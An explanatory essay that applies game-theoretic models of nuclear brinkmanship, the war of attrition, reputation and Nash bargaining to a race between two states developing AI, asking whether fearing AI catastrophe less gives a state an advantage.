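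The less fearful state, B, thus quits twice as fast as A, the same reversal as in the mixed equilibrium of one-shot chicken. B loses 62 percent of the time and A 31 percent, and the remaining 6.9 percent of contests end in disaster. With equal fears, 5.3 percent would end in disaster. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) argue in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* that this equilibrium is fragile once the payoffs during the contest vary randomly and the two players would get different payoffs from quitting. That is a reason to set the equilibrium aside, but it doesn't settle which state quits.

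In the mixed equilibrium, the total risk of disaster does not depend on how quickly the danger builds. Doubling the hazard rate doubles the rate at which both states quit, so the contest lasts half as long on average. Powell credits Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) with a more general version of this neutrality result, in which the risk states run in equilibrium does not depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous. If it becomes dangerous faster, states drop out sooner, because they care about risk and not about time.

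In an AI race, a safety technique that halved the monthly danger might therefore not make the contest safer, because the states could respond by holding out twice as long. But this result requires both states to notice the change and to care only about the risk and the prize, and a government with an election or a budget deadline also cares about time. The result is also no argument against measures that make a disaster less likely after the contest is over.

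### A small chance that a state never quits

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, show how slight uncertainty about whether a rival is stubborn can leave a war of attrition with only one equilibrium. Their bargainers divide a sum of money. Each might be a type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less, and an ordinary bargainer can pretend to be that type. Delay hurts ordinary bargainers because they are impatient. In the running example, delay is harmful because it risks disaster, but the argument works the same way.

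Suppose A and B each have a 5 percent chance of being a state that never quits. Otherwise they are ordinary states, with known costs of 19 for A and 10 for B. While the contest lasts, ordinary states must still quit at rates that keep each other indifferent between quitting and staying in, so overall B quits at nine times the hazard rate and A at 4.5 times.

The longer a state goes without quitting, the more likely it seems that it never will. An ordinary B would quit faster than an ordinary A, so B's reputation grows faster while it stays in. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance that B had not quit would fall to 5 percent after about 33 months, and if it was still in, it would then be certain never to quit. A would need 67 months from the same starting point.

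But the two states have to reach certainty at the same moment. If B reached it first, an ordinary A would give up immediately, knowing that waiting was useless. An ordinary B that foresaw this would not quit just before it was due to win, so it would no longer be quitting at the rate that keeps A indifferent, and the equilibrium would break down.

A can only catch up by giving way with some probability at the very start, so that staying in already suggests stubbornness. Over 33 months at its normal rate of giving way, A's chance of still being in falls to 22.4 percent of its starting value. That chance has to end at 5 percent, so it must start at 0.05/0.224, which is also 22.4 percent. A therefore gives way at once with a probability of about 78 percent. B, which would have quit twice as fast in the mixed equilibrium, now usually wins, because its faster rate of quitting makes its persistence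 more convincing.

The risk of disaster also falls when B puts the harm at 10 rather than 19. If both states put it at 19, neither has to catch up, and neither gives way at the start. Each state quits at nine times the hazard rate, so disaster comes before either quits about 1 time in 19. The small chance that neither ever quits raises the total risk to about 5.4 percent. If B puts the harm at 10, only 22.4 percent of contests continue past the first moment, and about 7.6 percent of those end in disaster, for a total risk of about 1.7 percent.

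The outcome depends on how likely the states are to be stubborn, in a direction that may be surprising.

| Chance that each state never quits | A gives way at once | Disaster, both costs at 19 | Disaster, B's cost at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 78% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 5.3% | 0.2% |

The less likely it is that either state is stubborn, the more certain A is to give way. Abreu and Gul likewise find that delay and waste disappear as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero. If z is that chance, the same for both states, the probability that A gives way at once is

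1 − z^(1 − (d_B − s)/(d_A − s)).

The result here depends mostly on the ratio of the two costs, not their size. With costs of 1,900 and 1,000 and a 5 percent chance of stubbornness, A would still give way at once about 76 percent of the time. In one-shot chicken, by contrast, the range in which lower fear was decisive almost vanished at those costs. A small gap in fear has less effect. If B puts the harm at 17, the probability that A gives way at once falls to 28 percent.

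Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson reach a similar result in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"* by assigning each player a specific "irrational" strategy. For some choices of these strategies, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which the weaker player concedes immediately.

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, object that including "crazy" players who fight forever in a model abandons a core principle of game theory, which is to study rational actors. They also prove that, when players do not know how much the prize is worth to each other, including such players leaves a single equilibrium only if that value has an upper limit.

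A state can also fail to quit for reasons other than madness. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, uses a version of the war of attrition in which a player who tries to leave may be unable to. This seems to fit a government that has agreed to stop but cannot make its companies or its military comply. A government convinced that its AI systems could never escape its control would also have no reason to quit out of fear.

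A more serious weakness for B is that its advantage depends on the two states being about equally likely to be stubborn. If B's chance of never quitting is 5 percent, A becomes the stronger side once its own chance exceeds about 22 percent. At 30 percent, B is the side that might give way at the start, with a probability of about 44 percent. If B's chance is only 0.1 percent, A needs a little over 3 percent. So a fearful state with a reputation for never giving in, or with a government that plainly cannot stop its own program, could beat a bolder rival.

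### What a mistaken belief is worth

In the 5 percent case, A gives way at once about 78 percent of the time, and B gains 1. Otherwise the contest continues, and an ordinary B is then no better off than if it quit and lost 1, so its expected payoff is about 0.55. If both states put the harm at 19, an ordinary B would expect −1, because A would have no reason to give way at the start and B would be indifferent between fighting and quitting.

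Now suppose that B is wrong and would really lose 19 in a disaster. It makes the same choices but loses 9 more in each disaster than it expected. An ordinary B ends up in a disaster about 1.4 percent of the time, a little below the overall figure of 1.7 percent, which includes the cases where B never quits. Its true expected payoff is therefore about 0.42, which is about 0.13 less than B thinks but far better than the −1 it would have received if it had known the truth.

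An ordinary A expects −1 whether B fears the disaster as much as A does or only about half as much, so B's gain does not come at A's expense. When their fears are equal, the two states waste the value of the prize in a dangerous contest over who will quit. When B mistakenly fears the disaster less, they mostly avoid that contest.

The error helps only because A knows about B's belief and does not share it. In the next table, A and B each again have a 5 percent chance of never quitting, and each would actually lose 19 in a disaster.

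| What the states believe | Risk of disaster | B's payoff as B sees it | B's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put the harm at 19 | 5.4% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| B puts it at 10, and A knows | 1.7% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Both put it at 10 | 10.1% | −1.00 | −1.86 |
| B puts it at 10, but A thinks B puts it at 19 | 9.8% | −0.13 | −1.00 |

In the third row, A has taken B's confidence as evidence that the danger is smaller than A thought, which is a natural reaction if B has good engineers. A then becomes as bold as B, so B loses its advantage and the risk of disaster nearly doubles. B would have been better off if its confidence had not persuaded A.

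For the error to benefit B, winning must also make B safe. If B's confidence made it careless with the technology after A gave way, it could lose everything it had gained. An ordinary B wins about 84 percent of the time, and a disaster after a win would turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 19. If A's behavior stayed the same, an extra disaster risk of about 8.5 percent after each win would cancel the benefit of the error.

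The last row assumes that B knows of A's misjudgment. A doesn't give way at the start, and B stays in until it becomes certain that A will never quit. B thinks it has done much better than it would have with A's level of fear. Its true payoff is exactly the same as if both had feared the disaster equally, but the risk of disaster has risen from 5.4 to 9.8 percent.

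## Brinkmanship when fear is hidden: being believed, bluffing and more dangerous crises

A government does not publish how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, so its rival has to guess. Powell's 2003 article includes a model of brinkmanship in which each state knows its own resolve but can only estimate how likely each possible level of resolve is in its rival, and the rival knows that estimate. In this model, fearing disaster less and having a reputation for fearing it less both help a state, and it can have either advantage without the other.

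### How much risk a state bids

As in the auction described earlier, each state decides how much total risk it will accept before it quits. Staying in for another moment is worthwhile if the chance that the rival quits in that moment, multiplied by w + s, is at least the chance of disaster multiplied by d − s. For A, w + s is 2 and d − s is 18, so A stays in while B seems at least nine times as likely to quit as disaster is to happen. For B, the threshold is 4.5 times.

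The same two ratios appeared in the mixed equilibrium of the war of attrition, where they made the less fearful state quit twice as fast. This no longer happens when fear is hidden. The most fearful states quit early, so the longer a contest lasts, the less fearful the remaining rival is likely to be and the less likely it is to quit soon. The ratio therefore falls over time. A state with A's fear quits when the ratio drops to nine, and a state with B's fear waits until it drops to 4.5.

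To get exact bids, Powell assumes a particular pattern of beliefs. Let x = R/(1 − R), which is 1/9 for A and 2/9 for B. The rival thinks the chance that a state's x exceeds any given value is e^(−√x/t), where a higher t means that the state looks tougher. A state then bids a total risk of

1 − exp(−t_own x^(3/2) / (3 t_rival²)).

A state's bid rises with its own resolve and with how tough it looks, and falls with how tough its rival looks. A state that looks tough can expect its rival to give up early, so it has more reason to wait.

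In Powell's main example, each state sees a 50 percent chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, which makes t about 0.48 for both. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs an average risk of only about 1.5 percent, for two reasons. Resolve measures what a state would risk to be *sure* of prevailing, but in this contest a higher bid only somewhat improves its chances, so the formula gives a bid of about 2.5 percent. The rival also often quits before the risk gets that high, which brings the average down to 1.5 percent.

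If B's loss from disaster falls from 19 to 10 and nobody else finds out, its bid rises from 2.5 to 7.0 percent. B would then outlast a rival drawn at random from Powell's distribution about 62 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. Its expected payoff would improve modestly, from about −0.28 to −0.08, but the average risk of disaster would more than double, from 1.5 to 3.4 percent.

If B is wrong about the harm and would really lose 19, its true expected payoff is about −0.38, worse than the −0.28 it would get if it knew the truth. The earlier mistake helped B because A knew about it and gave way. Here A doesn't know, so the mistake only leads B to take risks it would reject if it knew the true harm.

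### Why doubt is dangerous

The next table keeps A's resolve at 10 percent and B's at 18.2 percent and changes only what A believes about B's resolve. "A's guess" is the level that A thinks B's resolve is equally likely to be above or below. B's guess about A stays at 10 percent. The bids come from Powell's formula and, like the other figures in this example, are illustrative.

| A's guess about B's resolve | A's bid | B's bid | Who prevails if there is no disaster | Risk of disaster |
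|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.0% | 3.1% | A | 3.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 4.9% | A | 4.9% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 7.0% | B | 2.5% |
| 18.2% | 1.3% | 9.8% | B | 1.3% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 13.3% | B | 0.7% |

B is the more resolute state in every row, but it loses in the first two because A thinks B is timid and is prepared to wait. B knows this, so it gives up sooner than it otherwise would. A's bid of 13 percent is higher than A's own resolve because A expects B to quit long before the risk gets that high. The risk of disaster peaks at about 5 percent, when A's guess is a little above 5 percent and the two bids are equal. It is lower on either side of that point because one state then has good reason to leave early.

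Powell finds the same rise and fall when he varies one state's beliefs from near certainty that its rival is weaker to near certainty that its rival is stronger. A clear balance of resolve again prevents a crisis, and a nearly clear one keeps any crisis short.

More accurate beliefs can increase the danger. If better intelligence raises A's guess from 2 to 5 percent, A is closer to the truth, but the risk rises from 3.1 to 4.9 percent. The danger falls only once A's guess has moved far enough for A to recognize that B is the stronger side. So if two governments share only some information about how they see AI risk, they could make a standoff more dangerous, even if sharing more would make it safer.

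Powell also adds a stage before the contest, in which the United States decides whether to intervene against a small nuclear state and that state decides whether to resist. He defines a "rogue" as a state that is more determined to prevail than others and so will run more risk. As the small state appears more of a rogue, the United States becomes less likely to intervene, the risk of disaster rises and then falls, and the small state's expected payoff rises throughout. A government therefore has little reason to stop cultivating a reputation for low fear, even at the point where it makes the confrontation most dangerous.

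These bids describe only one equilibrium. In some others, one state holds out much longer than its resolve would suggest because its rival expects it to, as in the lopsided outcomes of the war of attrition.

### When greater resolve makes a state worse off

An earlier model with less tidy results, Powell's (1988) *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, has two states bargain in turns, each uncertain of the other's resolve. Powell found that the more resolute state may not prevail, and that greater resolve may reduce both a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff. Reducing misperception could also destabilize the crisis. The table above already shows a more resolute state losing and better information adding to the danger, but it is harder to see how a state's own resolve could hurt it.

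Fearing disaster less can't lower a state's payoff or its chance of winning if its rival doesn't know about it. Suppose A cannot tell whether B puts the harm from disaster at 19 or at 10. A has to treat both versions of B alike. The bolder version, which puts the harm at 10, could copy every move of the more fearful one. It would then have the same chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, and it would mind the disaster less. It would depart from that plan only by accepting more risk in return for a better chance of winning.

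A reversal can happen only if the rival knows about the boldness and reacts to it, as in this short game. B either gives way or takes a step with an 8 percent risk of disaster. If no disaster follows, A either yields or refuses. If A refuses, B must either give way or take a second step with a 20 percent risk. An ordinary B gives way at this point because the risk is too high, whether it puts the harm from disaster at 19 or at 10. But A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B would go ahead regardless.

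An ordinary B that takes the first step is bluffing. A would always refuse if B always bluffed, and always yield if B never did. In equilibrium B bluffs about 9 percent of the time, and A refuses just often enough to make bluffing no better for B than giving way at once. If B's loss from disaster is 19, the first step's 8 percent risk of disaster weighs heavily on B, and A needs to refuse only 22 percent of the time. If B's loss is 10 and A knows it, the same risk deters B less, and A has to refuse 61 percent of the time. A bluff that avoids disaster then succeeds 39 percent of the time instead of 78 percent.

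So B's lower fear halves the success rate of its bluffs. Its payoff as an ordinary state stays at −1, and A also resists more often when B really would go ahead. If B's cost were 10 but A still believed it was 19, A would refuse only 22 percent of the time and B's expected payoff from bluffing would be about −0.28.

Powell's 1988 game is longer than this one, but its reversal probably comes from the same assumption, that the rival knows about the change in resolve and adjusts its resistance. Payoff and resolve can also move in opposite directions for a simpler reason. If losing is worse for a state, it has greater resolve but also suffers more whenever it loses.

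In the 2003 model, a reputation for toughness helps a state because its rival then considers every high level of resolve more likely, including levels at which a state would almost never quit. In the bluffing game, A learns only that B is bold enough to take the first step, not that B would take the second. B would benefit if A thought it more likely to continue to the end. If A put that chance above about 36 percent, A would always yield.

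In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Schram and Kenkel look for results that hold across many kinds of bargaining games. They use mechanism design, which relies on incentive arguments like the one about copying above and so does not depend on who moves when. They find that in brinkmanship, more resolved states generally take greater risks of escalation and do better. The result is less clear in what they call contests of capabilities, where states also compete with limited measures that affect both the risk and the political outcome. There, more resolved states may choose less risky or less decisive measures.

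### Power as well as risk

In the models so far, a state can only add risk and wait. Governments in a crisis also use force, which improves their chance of winning but also affects the danger. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) models a challenger that chooses how much military power to use, knowing that more power brings more risk. The more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less power the challenger uses. A defender known to have little fear of catastrophe therefore benefits even if a fight occurs, because it faces a weaker attack.

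The 2015 model also produces what scholars of nuclear strategy call the stability-instability paradox. When a given increase in power adds more risk, intense conflict becomes less likely and low-level conflict more likely.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes the assumption that more force always means more risk. He points out that conventional wars turn nuclear through accidents and misjudgments, which need time to happen, and that one-sided wars end quickly. If p is the defender's chance of winning, the war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)) and turns nuclear at a rate of n. The chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is

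n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))),

which is highest when the two sides are evenly matched. If n is a tenth of the rate at which an even war ends conventionally, an even war has about a 9 percent chance of turning nuclear. When one side is 90 percent likely to win, the chance is about 3.5 percent. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully when earlier theory would have predicted restraint.

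To deter an attack in this model, a defender must be strong enough to be willing to fight, and strong enough to make war a bad bet for the challenger. Write v for a state's value of the disputed asset, c for its running cost of fighting and N for its cost of a nuclear exchange, with D for the defender and C for the challenger. The defender's chance of winning must then be at least as high as both of these:

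- 1 − αv_D/(c_D + nN_D), for the defender to be willing to fight
- αv_C/(c_C + nN_C), for the challenger to stay away

In Schram's formulas, only the higher of the two thresholds matters. If the first is higher, a defender that fears a nuclear exchange less can deter with smaller forces. If the second is higher, the defender's lower fear makes no difference, because its willingness to fight was never in doubt. A less fearful challenger raises the second threshold, so the defender may have to arm more or give up the asset. The value of lower fear therefore depends on which state's doubts are keeping the peace.

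The AI counterpart of a short war would be a sprint by a state with a large lead, which might carry less total risk than a long race between equals. But Schram's model applies only where the danger comes from fighting. He excludes the Cuban missile crisis because its nuclear risk arose without a war, and the risk in an AI race also arises without one, from the race itself.

### The Cuban missile crisis

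In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal, and Soviet leader Khrushchev agreed six days later. Dixit and colleagues describe the blockade as a probabilistic threat. It was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but Kennedy did not fully control what might follow. The risk had to be high enough to persuade Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles while remaining tolerable to Kennedy.

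They state these limits only in words, but the payoffs used here give them numbers. Suppose one state threatens another with a risk q of disaster if the target defies it. If no disaster follows, a defiant target keeps the prize. The target complies if q is higher than its resolve, so that is the floor. The threatener also has to allow for a chance h that the target will defy any threat. Making the threat beats giving way if

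q ≤ ((1 − h)/h) × (w + s)/(d − s),

where w, s and d are the threatener's own. That is the ceiling.

| Chance that the target defies any threat (h) | Workable risk when B threatens A | Workable risk when A threatens B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% to 66.7% | 18.2% to 33.3% |
| 50% | 10% to 22.2% | None |
| 75% | None | None |

If both states put the harm at 19 and h is 50 percent, either can make a useful threat only if the risk is between 10 and 11.1 percent. If B puts the harm at 10 instead, the ceiling on its own threats doubles to 22.2 percent, and the floor for threats against it rises from 10 to 18.2 percent. B now has more room for error, while A can no longer make a useful threat because that floor is above its 11.1 percent ceiling. The extra room matters in practice, since neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could set the risk precisely. Dixit and colleagues add that the disaster may also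 happen by accident when the target complies, which would lower the ceiling.

A one-sided threat does not explain why Khrushchev sent the missiles if he could foresee having to withdraw them. Dixit and colleagues argue that he thought Kennedy weak after their meeting in Vienna and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and expected him to accept the missiles. Their main model is therefore two-sided, with thirteen steps, one for each day from October 16 to 28. Each day, each state either concedes or holds out. If both hold out, the probability of disaster is 1 percent on the first day and reaches 100 percent on the last. A state gains 1 by winning and loses 1 by conceding. Each side's loss from disaster is hidden from the other and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, so there is a 10 percent chance that a given side will never concede.

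In equilibrium, a state concedes once its cost of disaster is above that day's threshold. The threshold falls over time, so each day its rival holds out, a state learns that the rival is less afraid than it might have been. If Khrushchev had in effect decided to concede by October 22, as Soviet records suggest, his cost was about 4.3. By the last two days, only states with a cost below 1.8 remain, and many of those will never concede. In the model, the risk of disaster is nearly 50 percent on Saturday the 27th and nearly 60 percent over the whole crisis.

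Those figures describe a crisis that has already lasted a long time. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, both sides would have a cost below 1.8 in only about 3 percent of cases, so most contests in the model would end much earlier. Dixit and colleagues also emphasize that the inputs are informed guesses. They report that changing the maximum cost to anything between 5 and 20 made no substantial difference. With a maximum of 20, A's cost of 19 would put it among the first to concede, while B would fall in the middle.

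The model does not show why the two sides held out so long. They may have minded a nuclear war less than one would expect, or thought it less likely than it was. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 percent on the day the blockade began, and others attribute to him a later estimate of between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser on the American side, and his immediate superiors put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They reasoned that American nuclear superiority left Khrushchev no choice but to back down. Ellsberg later concluded that the higher estimates had been right, and that he and other junior advisers had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

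Each side also misread the other's fear. By October 25 the Soviet leadership was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but the Americans did not know this. On the 26th Khrushchev offered that trade privately, then hardened his terms. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the US Navy's gentle enforcement of the blockade emboldened him, as did an influential American columnist's proposal to trade the Soviet missiles for American ones in Turkey. Kennedy wanted the Navy to show restraint to keep the risk down, but Khrushchev seems to have taken that restraint for fear.

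### Bluffing and costly signals

In Powell's 2003 model, a state's expected payoff rises with how resolute its rival believes it to be, whatever its actual resolve. Every government therefore has a reason to say it is unafraid. A minister who calls AI catastrophe a fantasy may believe it, but a frightened minister would have reason to say the same, so the statement alone should change the rival's mind very little.

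A signal is informative if a fearful state would not find it worth sending, which is a demanding test. Suppose A would give way once convinced that B's loss from disaster was 10 and not 19, and B tries to prove this by running some risk. If B's loss were 19, it would still run a risk of up to 10 percent, its resolve, to win this way. The proof must therefore carry a risk of more than 10 percent. A B with a loss of 10 would accept up to 18.2 percent, but even at 10 percent its expected payoff would be about −0.10. This is no better than the −0.08 it could expect from entering Powell's contest with its fear still hidden, where the average risk was only 3.4 percent.

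B cannot prove that it is bold by spending money, because the fearful version of B would pay any sum that the bold version would. Being believed is worth 2 to B whether it would lose 19 or 10 in a disaster, since A gives way and no further risk follows. A state that spends heavily on computing power may prove that it badly wants to win, which also raises its resolve, but the spending reveals little about its fear. Schram finds that states that signal resolve through the size of their forces have fewer conflicts and a lower risk of nuclear exchange than states that signal by taking nuclear risks. In his model, however, resolve means how much a state values the prize. Spending could reveal something about fear if the investment were useful only in a long and dangerous race, since a fearful state would expect to leave such a race early.

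For AI, the most informative signals would be acts that expose a state to danger from its own systems. A government might drop safety tests before release, or let AI systems run its military communications or power grid with little human supervision. Even these acts would be hard to interpret, because the government may think disaster unlikely, be unable to control its companies, or be testing the systems in secret while claiming not to. Safety work is much easier to hide than a naval blockade. Visible precautions are no easier to interpret, because a state that takes them may look frightened, as Kennedy's Navy did, when it is only careful.

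Some leaders have tried to get around the problem by appearing irrational. According to the "madman theory", which Richard Nixon embraced, a leader can make a ruinous threat credible by seeming mad enough to carry it out. In the terms used here, such a leader tries to look like the state that never quits. Roseanne McManus, in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), compared leaders by their reputations for madness and found that such a reputation tended to weaken deterrence, though it sometimes helped in a crisis. Joshua Schwartz ran five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) and found limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significant political harm at home.

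These results concern perceived madness, which differs from low fear. A rival will give way only if it believes that doing so will end the danger. Dixit and colleagues point out that if the Soviets had thought Kennedy could not restrain generals who wanted to attack Cuba anyway, they would have seen nothing to gain by complying. A state that fears disaster less can still be trusted to stop once it has won, but a leader who seems mad cannot, which may be one reason the strategy does poorly outside a crisis.

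A leader may not need to seem mad to gain leverage. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, distinguish their argument from the madman theory and trace the danger to ordinary emotions. Leaders can usually still decide whether to escalate after an accident or a provocation, but anger, humiliation or a misreading of the other side may lead them to decide badly. The more a state fears that its rival will make such a choice, the more leverage the rival has. On this view, a government that fears AI catastrophe as much as its rival does could still win concessions if the rival doubted its self-control, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that it won them because it feared catastrophe less.

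## How large the advantage is

A government becomes bolder if it builds a missile defense or stops worrying about nuclear war, and the same formula describes both changes. In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defense. His secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, had argued that without one, rogue states could use "nuclear blackmail" to stop Western countries from resisting aggression. A few months after Bush's order, Powell used his model of brinkmanship to examine how much freedom of action a missile defense would give a government. His answer is one measure of what B might gain by fearing disaster less than A does.

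### A shield against disaster

In Powell's model, a defense doesn't make a crisis less likely to run out of control. It reduces the damage if that happens. Let e be the effectiveness of the defense, from 0 for a useless one to 1 for a perfect one. A disaster that would have cost d then costs (1 − e)d, and the state's effective resolve is

(w + s)/(w + (1 − e)d).

The table gives the result for a state with A's payoffs, so that w = s = 1 and d = 19.

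| Effectiveness (e) | Remaining cost of disaster | Effective resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 10% |
| 47% | 10 | 18% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 19% |
| 80% | 3.8 | 42% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 69% |
| 95% | 0.95 | No limit |

B puts the harm at 10, so it behaves like a state with a defense that is about 47 percent effective. Most of the increase in resolve comes at higher levels of effectiveness. The first 50 percentage points of effectiveness add only 9 points of resolve, while going from 80 to 90 percent adds 27. At 95 percent, a disaster would harm the state less than backing down would.

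For comparison, Powell cites a reported design requirement that the American system be 95 percent effective against a small attack. Former defense secretary William Perry expected it to reach 80 to 90 percent on the test range within a few years, and to do much worse in real use.

If the harm is close to extinction, a state needs far more optimism to get the same effect. With a harm of 1,900, it would have to discount 99 percent of the harm to reach the 10 percent resolve that A has in the running example.

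### What the shield buys

Powell added missile defense to his model of American intervention against a small nuclear state. In the model, a better defense makes the United States more likely to intervene and its rival less likely to resist, but both effects stay very small until the defense is very good.

The danger changes more as the defense becomes more effective. The chance that the confrontation runs out of control rises at first and falls only when the defense is very effective. In Powell's example, the defense has to be almost flawless before that chance drops below what it would be with no defense. The chance that a nuclear weapon hits the United States also rises and then falls.

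These results seem discouraging for B, whose lower fear helps it only as much as a 47 percent defense would, but they depend heavily on the rival. Powell's example assumes that the United States is 90 percent confident that its rival's resolve is 10 percent or higher, while the rival thinks there is an even chance that American resolve is 10 percent or lower. So the United States starts at a large disadvantage, which a moderate defense doesn't overcome.

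A simpler version of the model shows how much this matters. It leaves out the decisions to intervene and resist, as well as the cost of conventional fighting, and keeps only the contest in risk. As before, a higher t means that a state looks tougher to its rival. If both sides know how good the defense is, Powell's assumptions imply that the odds of the defended state outlasting its rival are

(t_own/t_rival)²/(1 − e).

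A defense that halves the harm a state would suffer in a disaster therefore doubles its odds of winning against any rival. A state with even odds would then win twice for every loss, but one with odds of 1 to 43 would still lose nearly every time. In the next table, the "even rival" looks exactly as tough as the defended state, and the "tough rival" is the one in Powell's example. The percentages for winning assume no disaster happens first.

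| Effectiveness | Wins against even rival | Disaster | Wins against tough rival | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.2% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 67% | 4.7% | 4% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 83% | 3.9% | 10% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 91% | 2.8% | 19% | 18.0% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.7% | 32% | 26.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.4% | 70% | 35.0% |

Against an even rival, B's level of optimism would raise its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 66 percent, with little change in the risk of disaster. Against the tough rival, the same optimism would raise its chance of winning from about 2 percent to 4 percent and triple the risk of disaster. That risk peaks at an effectiveness of 50 percent against the even rival and close to 99 percent against the tough one.

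Lower fear is most useful to a state that was already about as resolute as its rival. A state that starts out much less resolute gains little from becoming somewhat less afraid, and by pushing harder it makes it less clear which state is more resolute.

### Protection and confidence

A missile defense reduces the real harm from a disaster, whereas lower fear may reduce only the harm a state expects. Powell emphasizes that the United States runs more risk in his model because it has less to lose, not because anyone overrates the defense. The country's expected payoff rises even though a nuclear strike becomes more likely.

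A state that wrongly believes it has a defense runs the same extra risk as a state that has one, but without the protection. Against the tough rival, the crisis runs out of control in 9.7 percent of cases for a state whose defense stops 80 percent of attacks, so weapons get through in about 1.9 percent of cases. If the state only believed it had such a defense, and had convinced its rival of this, weapons would get through in all 9.7 percent. If it had no defense and did not believe it had one, they would get through in 0.9 percent.

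The defended state in Powell's model also gains because its rival knows about the defense and gives up sooner. Other governments can watch a missile test, but B's lower fear is much harder for A to see.

For AI, the equivalent of a missile defense would be something that let one country survive or contain an escaped system better than its rival could, such as the ability to run its power grid and hospitals without networked computers. A country with such protection would have good reason to be bolder, but it is hard to see what would protect one country alone from an extinction-scale disaster.

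### Dividing a prize

In the models so far, one state wins everything and the other loses. But an agreement to pause AI development would have terms that the two states could divide, such as how much computing power each keeps or which exports each allows. B might then get a larger share because it fears catastrophe less.

Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 to each state and the value of a share is proportional to its size. If talks fail, disaster follows with probability q; otherwise, both states get nothing. A still puts the harm from disaster at 19 and B at 10, so the expected value of failure is −19q for A and −10q for B.

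In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for problems of this kind. It measures how much each side gains compared with the failure of the talks, and picks the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If b is B's share, the product is

(b + qd_B)(1 − b + qd_A).

The two gains always add up to the same total, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

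b = 1/2 + q(d_A − d_B)/2.

| Risk of disaster if talks fail (q) | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 59% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 72.5% |
| 10% | 1.90 | 1.00 | 95% |

If failure carries no risk, the two states split the prize equally, no matter how much each fears disaster. As the risk grows, A's expected loss from failure grows faster than B's, so A has more reason to accept a poor deal. At a risk of about 11 percent, B gets the whole prize.

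B's share depends on the difference between the two states' losses in a disaster, so B keeps its advantage even when both think the disaster would be close to extinction. With losses of 1,900 for A and 1,000 for B, lower fear hardly ever decided one-shot chicken, but in this bargain B would get 95 percent of the prize at a risk of only 0.1 percent.

B could get the same advantage by thinking disaster is less likely than A does. If both states put the harm at 19, but A put the risk at 5 percent and B put it at 2.6 percent, B would again get 72.5 percent.

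The size of B's advantage also depends on what a state loses by getting nothing. In the earlier games, the loser got −1 rather than 0, so the difference between winning and losing was 2 instead of 1. If the same is true here and a failure without disaster is still worth 0, the gap in expected losses is divided by a prize twice as large, which halves B's advantage. At a 5 percent risk, B would get about 61 percent of the prize instead of 72.5 percent.

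B gains exactly what A loses, since the two shares always add up to 1. In the war of attrition, B gained by avoiding a wasteful contest, and A lost nothing.

B benefits here even if its belief is mistaken. If B would really lose 19 in a disaster, it still gets 72.5 percent of the prize at a 5 percent risk, instead of the 50 percent it would have got with an accurate belief. Because the talks succeed, B never suffers the harm it underestimated.

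All this assumes that A knows what B believes. If A thinks both states are equally afraid, it will expect an equal split. B may then have to decide whether to accept half the prize or demand more, say 72.5 percent, and risk a breakdown if A refuses. By its own estimate of the harm, B should make the demand if it is at least 82 percent sure that A will agree. If the harm is really 19, B should be at least 87 percent sure. B's error therefore makes it only a little too ready to gamble, but each failed gamble exposes both states to a 5 percent risk of disaster.

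### What makes talks end

Nash's rule doesn't specify how the bargaining takes place. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected it to a game in which two sides take turns making offers. The two sides might want to agree because they are impatient or because they worry that the talks will collapse first. When offers are frequent, either reason leads to a Nash split, but failure means endless deadlock for impatient bargainers and whatever follows the collapse for worried ones.

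Suppose the talks have a 10 percent chance of collapsing each time A or B rejects an offer, and a collapse has a 5 percent chance of leading to disaster. B gets 66 percent of the prize if A makes the first offer and 79 percent if B does. If the chance of a collapse after each rejection is only 1 percent, these figures become 72 and 73 percent, close to the 72.5 percent that Nash's rule gives.

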